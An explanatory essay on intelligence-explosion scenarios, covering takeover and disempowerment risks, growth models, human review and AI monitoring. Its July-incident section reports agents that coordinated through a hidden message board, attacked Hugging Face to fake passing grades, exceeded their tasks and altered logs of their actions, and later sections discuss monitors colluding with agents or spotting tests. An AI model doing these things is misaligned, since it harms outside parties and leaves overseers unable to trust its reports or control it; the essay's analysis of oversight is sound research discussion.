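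Davidson expects the leading powers to cooperate, because there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger. An author of the disempowerment paper replies that cooperation creates a new quarrel over how to divide the gains, a question with no obviously correct answer. The same author also expects safer AI systems to perform much worse than less safe ones. If so, competitors could know how to align AI and still not do it, for fear of losing.

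Wiblin describes a more hopeful possibility, in which rival powers jointly design an AI system to enforce their agreements. Each side could inspect the system beforehand, and it would keep enforcing the agreements even if one side became much stronger. Duvenaud agrees that AI could make coordination easier, but he worries that people will lose influence as this happens. By the time binding agreements are possible, people may have little say in what they contain.

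### Proposals to take neither path

The simplest alternative is the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Supporters have drafted an international agreement that would ban research towards superintelligence and research that would make the ban harder to verify. They think it would work if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

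MacAskill doubts that slowing AI now is the right aim. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he says he wants to slow the intelligence explosion itself but leans towards thinking that slightly faster progress before it would be good. An explosion that began earlier would have fewer chips, so it would be more drawn out, and society would notice the danger sooner. He admits he changes his mind about this. His argument is a reason for a halt to cover chip production as well as AI research. Covering both would also reduce the sudden advance that Bostrom fears after a pause.

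Aguirre proposes a narrower ban, on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks the danger comes from this combination, which would also let AI replace people entirely. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties. A program might be brilliant at designing drugs and work for days without help, but be unable to do anything else. A general scientific assistant might know more than any professor but act only when told to. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and expects them to deliver most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster scientific discovery.

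To enforce the ban, governments would measure companies' computing power and set hard limits on how much they could use to train or run a system. Features built into AI chips, which only a handful of companies make, could help enforce the limits. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, while makers of safer tools would get some legal protection. Developers would also need extensive proof of safety before building the most dangerous systems.

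Limits on computing power would need regular revision. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. If that continued, after three years a fixed limit would allow systems that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Autonomy is also hard to restrict, because a developer can turn a general assistant into an agent by giving it a goal, a computer and permission to keep going. Companies have built many such agents since Aguirre wrote in March 2025, so governments would now have to remove some existing abilities as well as forbid new ones.

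Tool AI would probably reduce the risk of a takeover more than the risk of gradual disempowerment, because a hundred narrow systems could still replace the workers in a hundred occupations. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud suspects that every stable good outcome requires strong global coordination, but that also frightens him, because a badly designed world authority could lock in a bad future.

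Davidson would object to a permanent ban for another reason. He thinks that if there were strong evidence that AI systems were deeply aligned, it could be a grave mistake not to let them make decisions, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Aguirre accepts that humanity might eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, but only after learning how to do so safely, and only as a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole.

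The table sets each bad outcome against the two paths.

| Bad outcome | Human-controlled path | AI-driven path |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | Possible if systems hide their aims during testing, or if methods that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones | Possible, with less chance that people notice in time |
| **Human takeover** | Possible if the people in control are a small group that nobody else can check | Possible if the systems do most of the work but still obey a small group |
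| **Gradual disempowerment** | Possible if people control how AI is built but let it replace them elsewhere | Possible, and people lose their role in AI research first |
| **Lock-in of bad values** | Possible if people make their own values permanent | Possible if AI systems pass on values that people never chose |
| **Lasting mistreatment of digital minds** | Possible if people wrongly treat them as property | Possible if AI systems exploit weaker ones |
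| **A permanent grab for space** | Possible if the first country to arrive keeps what it takes | Possible if AI systems expand before anyone agrees on rules |
| **War between rival projects** | Possible if one side fears that the other will dominate it | Possible for the same reason, with less time to negotiate |

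## How much speed human involvement takes away

An AI-driven explosion would leave people less time to notice a failing system or negotiate with a rival. How much less depends on what limits the speed of research. If the limit is training runs and scarce chips, people could review every step while adding almost no delay. If people are the slowest part of the process, removing them could make it many times faster.

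### How progress could feed on itself

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation like this:

rate of progress = *k* × *A*ʳ

*A* is some measure of AI capability, *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed, and *r* measures how strongly present capability affects further progress. If *r* is 1, every doubling of capability takes the same amount of time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

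Better AI systems add to the research workforce, which raises *r*. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, which lowers *r*. Chan and colleagues call *r* the returns to research effort and calculate it a little differently, by dividing the first effect by the second. Both versions are above 1 in the same cases, and both are about 1.39 for the average estimates below.

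Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made those estimates using historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central values for *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean progress accelerates once AI does all the research. The uncertainty is large, though. In two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1, and in one of them to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average, each doubling of training efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. They count the 17 months from when AI has fully taken over the research, and they assume that nothing else slows progress.

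The true value of *r* could be lower. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more chips. They also measured the research workforce by counting authors on published papers, which is a rough guide to how much work went into an advance. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them could raise *r*.

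The same calculation soon gives absurd results if it is continued. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, and infinitely many doublings would finish within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen, because AI must eventually reach physical limits, at which point *r* must fall below 1. But the calculation may go wrong long before that, since few of the steps in improving a model can be shortened indefinitely.

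### What would slow research down anyway

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow an explosion: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The value of *r* covers only diminishing returns.

A shortage of researchers would not slow AI research if AI systems became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and an AI agent produces roughly 500,000 in a day's research, so those chips could then do the work of about 20 million people. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low estimate far exceeds the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

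Twenty million researchers would still need chips for their experiments. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Nobody knows which is true, because a method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one.

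Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make up for this by trying many answers and learning from the ones that work. The same method should help with AI research, where an agent can change some code and quickly measure the effect, but in biology the agent might have to wait for cells to grow.

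There is even less evidence about the other two frictions. In a theoretical model by Davidson and three co-authors, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But nobody has established which tasks those would be or measured how much they would slow the rest. The main slow process is training, and it is unclear how much of the wait developers can avoid by refining existing models instead.

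Human review also slows research, and it takes away a larger share of the speed when the other steps are faster. If training takes three months and people then spend a month examining the new system, the cycle grows from three months to four, and research loses a quarter of its speed. If better methods cut training to a week, the same month of review would take away about four-fifths of the speed. A company that promises careful review today may therefore lose little speed at first but much more a few years later.

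### A shortest time for each cycle

AI improves in steps, because developers have to build a new system before it can help with the next one. The equation above instead treats improvement as continuous. Ord shows that improving in steps makes runaway growth much harder. Capability can reach infinity by a particular date only if the time needed to build each new system shrinks towards zero so quickly that infinitely many systems can be built by then, and if their combined gains grow without limit.

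Capability can grow without limit before a fixed date only if the cycles shrink fast enough. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length eventually passes any number of years, so capability is still finite on every date. If they last a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the total never passes two years. Larger gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly, even if each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date.

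Ord gives an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the research behind this. After the first doubling, these digital researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Any number of doublings could happen within four years.

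If a human review keeps every cycle at three months or more, the first four cycles still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so the review makes no difference for the first 3.75 years. After that, every cycle takes three months. Five more cycles finish by the end of year five, for a total of nine doublings, and computers are then 512 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed increases 16-fold every year.

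If each cycle must take at least a year, the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes a year. That allows four doublings by the end of year five, a 16-fold gain.

| Shortest cycle allowed | Gain by year 5 | Gain by year 10 | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No minimum** | No limit, even before year 4 | No limit | No limit |
| **3 months** | 512-fold | About 540 million-fold | 16-fold a year |
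| **1 year** | 16-fold | 512-fold | 2-fold a year |
| **2 years, as before AI took over** | 4-fold | 32-fold | 2-fold every two years |

Either review keeps the pace from becoming infinite, but the three-month review would hardly make it manageable, because each year would bring four doublings, which used to take eight years. With the one-year review, the pace ends up only twice as fast as before.

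Ord thinks there would probably be a shortest possible cycle even if nobody imposed one. In that case, progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a steady but much faster rate of growth, and level off as AI approached some limit on its capability. A rule that sets a longer minimum would slow the fast middle period and make it last longer.

However, a minimum cycle length doesn't limit how much changes in each cycle. In Solomonoff's example, every cycle brings one doubling, but AI systems that kept working during a year-long review might achieve several. If four yearly cycles multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would grow 1,024-fold in total. People would have a full year for the last review, but the system under review would be 16 times as capable as any they had examined before. A limit on how much capability may rise each month, which Ord also suggests, would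 prevent such jumps.

### People keeping some of the work

People could also slow the process by continuing to do part of the research themselves. Say a project used to take 100 days. People keep a tenth of the work, which still takes them 10 days, and AI does the rest 100 times faster, in 0.9 days. The project now takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster than before.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, even an infinitely fast AI can't make the whole process more than ten times faster if people keep a tenth of the work and do it at the old speed. If the AI is 100 times faster than people, the whole process becomes about twice as fast when people keep half the work, and about 50 times as fast when they keep a hundredth.

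If humans keep a tenth of the work, they therefore take away more than nine-tenths of the speed that full automation would bring, but each year still brings nine years of progress. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated further, because people would have to deal with a decade of advances each year.

The effect of keeping people involved is easier to judge as a delay. Ten years of research at the old pace would take about five weeks if AI did all of it and about 13 months if people still did a tenth of it, a difference of roughly a year. By the rough calculation from Bostrom's figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. People should be able to achieve a reduction that small if their work does catch dangerous mistakes.

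But it may be hard to keep people's share of the work at a tenth. In the 10.9-day project, the AI systems would spend about 92% of the time waiting for people, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips would badly want to use that time. It could let the AI systems start other projects while they waited, which would give people more results to check. It could also ask people to check less. The 10.9-day figure assumes that people and AI take turns, so people would slow the research down less if both worked at the same time.

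A simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) shows why a fixed delay affects a capable system more than a mediocre one. Agents look for useful discoveries by testing ideas, many of which are worthless. A highly intelligent agent picks the best available idea 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, while an ordinary agent picks the best one only 10% of the time. Each test takes both agents the same amount of time. When tests are quick, as they are in software, the intelligent agent finishes 8.6 times faster than the ordinary one. When some discoveries also require authorisation, it finishes only 2.8 times faster.

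Waiting for permission adds relatively little to the ordinary agent's total time, because that agent already wastes so much on bad ideas. The intelligent agent wastes hardly any, so waiting makes up much more of its total. In the physical world, slow experiments delay progress somewhat as an approval rule does. Even a perfect agent needs about 95 times as long there as in software, mainly because Luuk sets each physical test to take 100 times as long.

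These simulated agents never become more intelligent, so the simulation leaves out recursive self-improvement. It also leaves out competition, and Luuk admits that commercial pressure encourages companies to weaken approval rules. The simulation's result supports requiring approval for a few important steps, but the figure of 2.8 does not show how much time a real laboratory would lose.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

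AI isn't yet making research nine times faster, let alone a hundred. In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, recounts his argument that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability would add less speed than the last. Continued acceleration would therefore take exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

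Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with him about diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion, they think AI progress has accelerated but find that each further improvement requires more research spending. By their economic model, new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ideas also get harder to find in Ho and Whitfill's estimates, but progress still accelerates because the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

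In July, Tom Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test for whether AI acceleration is self-sustaining. To pass, AI must be able to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training. An explosion driven by software alone would have to pass this test. Chan and colleagues relied on that work to judge that AI hadn't reached this point by September, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

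Anthropic also reported in September that its pace had not shown a sustained doubling. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence of acceleration. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing staff and studying internal data. Their main result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

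METR based this largely on a score that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

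Naam had not seen these data. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one sudden improvement and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. So Naam's claim that nothing was speeding up now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic, but his argument about diminishing returns could still be right.

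The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

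Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing that evidence would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason for keeping the methods secret, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

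Anthropic has since gone further than METR did. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold.

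A doubled pace still doesn't pass Cunningham's test, because Anthropic keeps getting more chips and nobody has seen what would happen to its progress if it stopped getting them. Growing computing power can sustain progress even if it didn't cause the speedup. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but Naam and the economists dispute that it will compound.

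The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If staff really work 12 times faster but models improve only twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 45% of the process still runs at its old speed. That part could be experiments waiting for chips, training runs, or decisions that AI hasn't sped up. The employees may also be overestimating the gain. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

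Better measurements might not settle the question. Ord shows that even a well-measured period of acceleration can't prove that growth will continue in the same way, because later cycles could bring smaller gains or stop getting shorter. Near the boundary between an explosion and a slowdown, tiny differences would decide the outcome, and measures of AI capability are too rough to detect them. The size of an acceleration also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

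So far, the acceleration has happened with people still in charge. The Indian Express reports that people at Anthropic control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that to change suddenly. According to Noahpinion, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. If he is right, the share of the research that needs people could fall very quickly from half to a tenth. By the arithmetic above, research could then move at nine times its old pace instead of twice.

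## Whether people can keep control as AI does more of the work

Even if people did only a tenth of the research, they could still sign off on every new model. They would then have formal control, because nothing could go ahead without their approval. They would have effective control only if they could also find out that something was wrong and stop it in time. The human-controlled path requires effective control, because people who approve whatever reaches them aren't really deciding anything.

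A manager who has to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough if the changes are routine and a colleague has already tested them. But if one of them alters how the next model learns to behave, and she would need a week to understand it, her approval is little better than a guess. More time wouldn't help if she no longer had the skill to see the problem. Even if she did see it, her refusal would make no difference if her employer would overrule her to avoid leaving a billion dollars' worth of chips idle.

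Outsiders can't easily tell whether the people overseeing AI would stop a harmful change or just approve it, because the paperwork looks the same either way. A company could test this by hiding a harmful change among ordinary ones and seeing whether anybody stops it.

### Reviewers who fall behind

The most detailed evidence on what happens to human review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they take effect. The study covers 196,212 of them.

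Developers who adopted AI early were already producing far more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This kept company-wide changes, such as a busy spring, from being counted as an effect of AI.

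A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, and by then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle as before. Human review also declined, though the company had asked only for more code. Automated review overtook human review in coverage within months of the announcement, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

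However, the code didn't get measurably worse. Developers undid changes no more often than before and didn't have to make more fixes afterwards. This is evidence against the worry about human review. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what overworked people would have missed, or perhaps much of the old human review had never caught many problems.

But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a fault. They will soon notice a broken payment page, but may not notice a security weakness until someone exploits it. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people who work on it, as He and colleagues point out. A company could lose that knowledge for years before its developers began undoing more changes.

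Human review also seems thin in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted requests, those from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. When people worked without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny, as one would hope.

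AI companies have stronger reasons to check carefully, but their mistakes could also do more harm. A bug in customer-support software annoys customers until someone fixes it, but a fault in the code that trains an AI model could affect every later model, including those people rely on to look for faults.

Skill may be harder to preserve than time. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the people able to check AI's work are mostly experienced developers, and that relying on AI can erode such skills. A researcher who has read five thousand training logs may spot a strange one at a glance, but a successor who has read only summaries probably won't. A company could therefore keep effective control for several years by relying on experienced staff, even after it had stopped training people to replace them.

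### What happened in July

People at OpenAI lost effective control for several days in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July one agent set up a message board that others found. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

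The agents appeared to be trying to get a passing score. A mistake in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the program that marked it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the program to also check how they had obtained them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the marking worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that extra check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

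Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. At least one refused because it judged the plan malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the name of the agent that refused so that people could honour it.

The agents cooperated to achieve things none of them could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the group could learn from the results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. A monitor that judged each agent separately could easily miss a plan spread across hundreds of them.

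The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators don't know why so many ended at about the same time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report on the incident. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any point, but it apparently didn't know the attack was happening.

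The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although all the alterations were small. This is worrying because overseers normally assume that the transcripts they read are accurate.

Even afterwards, the investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, more than people could read, and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A small part of the activity they were investigating was missing from their data.

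The incident does offer some hope for oversight. The agents often explained plainly what they were doing and why, so a monitor that read those explanations at the time might well have raised the alarm. But Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If later agents reveal less of their reasoning, monitors and investigators will have less evidence.

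One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A warning is most useful if people find out what caused the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, long enough for a fast explosion to produce several more generations of AI.

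OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming, but that METR considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents when making its own editorial decisions. METR stands by its findings. A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

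### How well people can judge the pace

People also need to know how quickly AI is taking over the research to know when to strengthen their checks. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that even well-informed people can misjudge this. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR eventually estimated a speedup of about two times.

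Even people with inside access to Anthropic find it difficult to judge how much AI is speeding up its work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered employees' estimate of a twelvefold gain in productivity very weak evidence, partly because they had put little effort into their answers. METR interviewed about 15 key staff and saw a great deal of internal data, but its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it learned more. Publishing everything would not settle the matter either, since METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

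METR, an outside reviewer, has also found weaknesses in Anthropic's account of the risks. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic's next report came out in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

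Anthropic may have been right about the danger each time, but effective control also depends on good reasons for that conclusion. A company using a poor method may correctly decide that this year's model is safe, then wrongly decide the same about next year's. A threshold is also useful only if people notice when they cross it.

The public knows about these weaknesses because Anthropic gave METR access, which counts in the company's favour. The reviews found problems that Anthropic had missed or played down in its reports, so outside scrutiny can improve control even when the company does most of the work in private. But Anthropic invited METR and decided what METR could publish, whereas audits required by law wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill.

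### AI as the overseer

Anthropic's agents already do far more than people can check, so other AI systems do most of the checking. People therefore depend almost entirely on those systems' judgement to learn of serious problems. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved challenge.

People need an AI overseer because they can't judge all of an AI system's work themselves, but for the same reason they can't easily judge the overseer's work. A further system could check the overseer, but people would then need a reason to trust that system.

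METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed AI agents' actions to detect when they were secretly working on a different task from the one METR had given them. The model's accuracy depended on how capable it was compared with the agents. If a company uses its newest model to monitor an equally advanced agent, that model is the best able to understand what the agent is doing, but people have had the least time to study it, and it may share the agent's faults. An older model is more familiar but may be too weak to notice anything wrong.

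A slower pace makes this choice easier. Suppose people need six months to test a monitor before they trust it. If a new generation of agents arrives every three months, a trusted monitor will be two generations behind the agents it watches. If one arrives every two weeks, it will be 13 generations behind.

One way out of the circle is to use AI for work whose results people can check without trusting the AI. An agent might take a month to find a flaw in a program, but a person can confirm it in a minute by making the program fail. Mathematicians can likewise use a simple, well-understood program to check a long formal proof from a system they don't trust.

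Chan and colleagues report that autonomous AI systems have produced better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. If AI systems could do the same for many problems, people could judge the results without repeating the work.

But people can't measure success on every safety problem. Suppose an automated researcher finds a training method that reduces detected lies by 90%. The method may have made the model more honest or taught it to lie more convincingly, and the measurement would be the same in both cases. It is even harder to test whether a system would keep behaving well once it was too powerful to stop.

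AI may also be slowest at learning to solve these problems. Learning by trial and error requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success. Capabilities that are easy to test could therefore improve faster than the judgement needed to oversee them. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic relies on a score from easily checked tasks, and Infobae reports that METR thinks the estimate could exaggerate the real improvement for that reason.

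Developers can measure how well some oversight works by planting faults. If they hide 200 harmful changes in a large body of code and an AI monitor finds 190, they know that it catches about 95% of changes like those, without relying on the monitor's own assessment. They could also use planted faults to train better monitors, because they know the right answer in every case.

The result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant. A capable monitor might also recognise the planted faults as a test and work harder on them than on real ones. The agents in the July incident put a lot of effort into guessing how OpenAI would mark their work, so developers can't assume that a system will ignore that it is being tested.

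Using several monitors can help if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If they were copies of the same model, they would both miss nearly the same 10%, so the second would add almost nothing. Models from one company probably fall in between, since they are often trained on similar data with similar methods. Monitors could also cooperate with the agents they are supposed to watch. The agents in July found ways to work together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

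People could also check one system thoroughly, have it help check a slightly stronger one, and so on. No overseer would then be much weaker than the system it was checking, but small errors would add up. If each check independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 60% for ten checks and about 36% for twenty. People could improve these odds by stopping every few generations to do a fresh check themselves, if they still had the time and skill.

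None of these methods is enough alone, but they suggest that people don't have to do any fixed share of the research to stay in control. They could leave nearly all of it to AI if they planted faults, confirmed results and investigated failures themselves, and halted the research whenever their tests showed that the monitors were missing too much. This would take far fewer people than the research itself. But those people would have to be skilled enough that they could be improving the models instead, and they would need the authority to stop a training run that everyone else in the company wanted to continue.

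The human-controlled path could therefore remain possible after AI takes over most of the research, but at least one leading company failed to keep effective control in July 2026, when people were still doing much of the work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. If Todd is right, companies would have about a year to develop better checks while they still employ people who have done the research themselves.

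## Which path spreads power and which concentrates it

If a company's checks work, its AI systems obey it and its staff can stop them. People outside the company would still live with very powerful systems that obey somebody else. How much say those people have depends partly on whether the company needs anything from them.

### What the leader needs from others

In a software intelligence explosion, the leading company needs very little from outside, because it already has its chips and its AI systems write better algorithms to run on them. Davidson and colleagues reason that whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can improve faster and reach more advanced capabilities first. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and most of the leading developers are American. If the explosion were large enough, power could end up with one country or even one company.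 The Dutch and Japanese governments would have nothing to withhold, though the American government could still cut off the electricity.

Power would be spread more widely if progress also depended on better chips. An AI system might design an excellent chip in a week, but nobody could use it until a factory in Taiwan or South Korea made it, probably with Dutch machines. The owners of the existing chips and algorithms would still run the research, but each country in the supply chain could delay it and could ask for access to the resulting AI in return for its help.

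A full-stack explosion also needs mines, power stations and new factories, so it favours countries that can expand their industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues think this kind of explosion is more likely than the others to heavily involve China and the Gulf states, because of their industry and permissive regulation. Authoritarian governments may have this advantage more generally, since they can clear land for a power station without years of public hearings.

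| Kind of explosion | Who has power over it | Countries most likely to be involved | Chance that progress would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The United States | About 50% |
| **AI-technology** | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industry | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | About 75% |
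| **Full-stack** | The same owners, the chip industry and much of the rest of industry | The United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | About 90% |

By Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, there is about an even chance that progress could accelerate with help only from the owners of chips and algorithms. By the same estimates, there is a 25% chance that it would also need the chip industry, and a 15% chance that it would need mines, power stations and new factories as well.

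The later stages can spread power only if the earlier ones haven't already settled who has it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software alone isn't enough, so suppliers could bargain from the start. In another, software gains are equivalent to a thousandfold increase in computing power, or about three years of progress at the recent pace, before they slow down. The leader would have a large advantage but would still need other countries. In their fastest scenario, software gains are equivalent to at least a millionfold increase in computing power within months, and the new technology also shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. A company in that position might find a design that doesn't require a reluctant supplier, or help its government threaten one.

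Spreading power among countries also doesn't necessarily spread it among their people. If robots do the mining and building, a full-stack explosion gives bargaining power to the owners of mines and factories but not to miners or builders, whose strikes would no longer have any effect. Most people might still live under dictators even if no single company ruled the world.

How an intelligence explosion distributes power depends on which inputs it needs and how quickly it goes, not on whether people direct the research. A project under human control can therefore concentrate power more than any other. Suppose forty scientists at one company read every result, approve every model and spread a software explosion over ten months. They control every step, and everyone else depends on them and their employer. Now suppose AI systems direct their own research but need chips from six countries and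 energy from ten. People understand much less of what is happening, but many governments and companies could stop it.

### Taking power without followers

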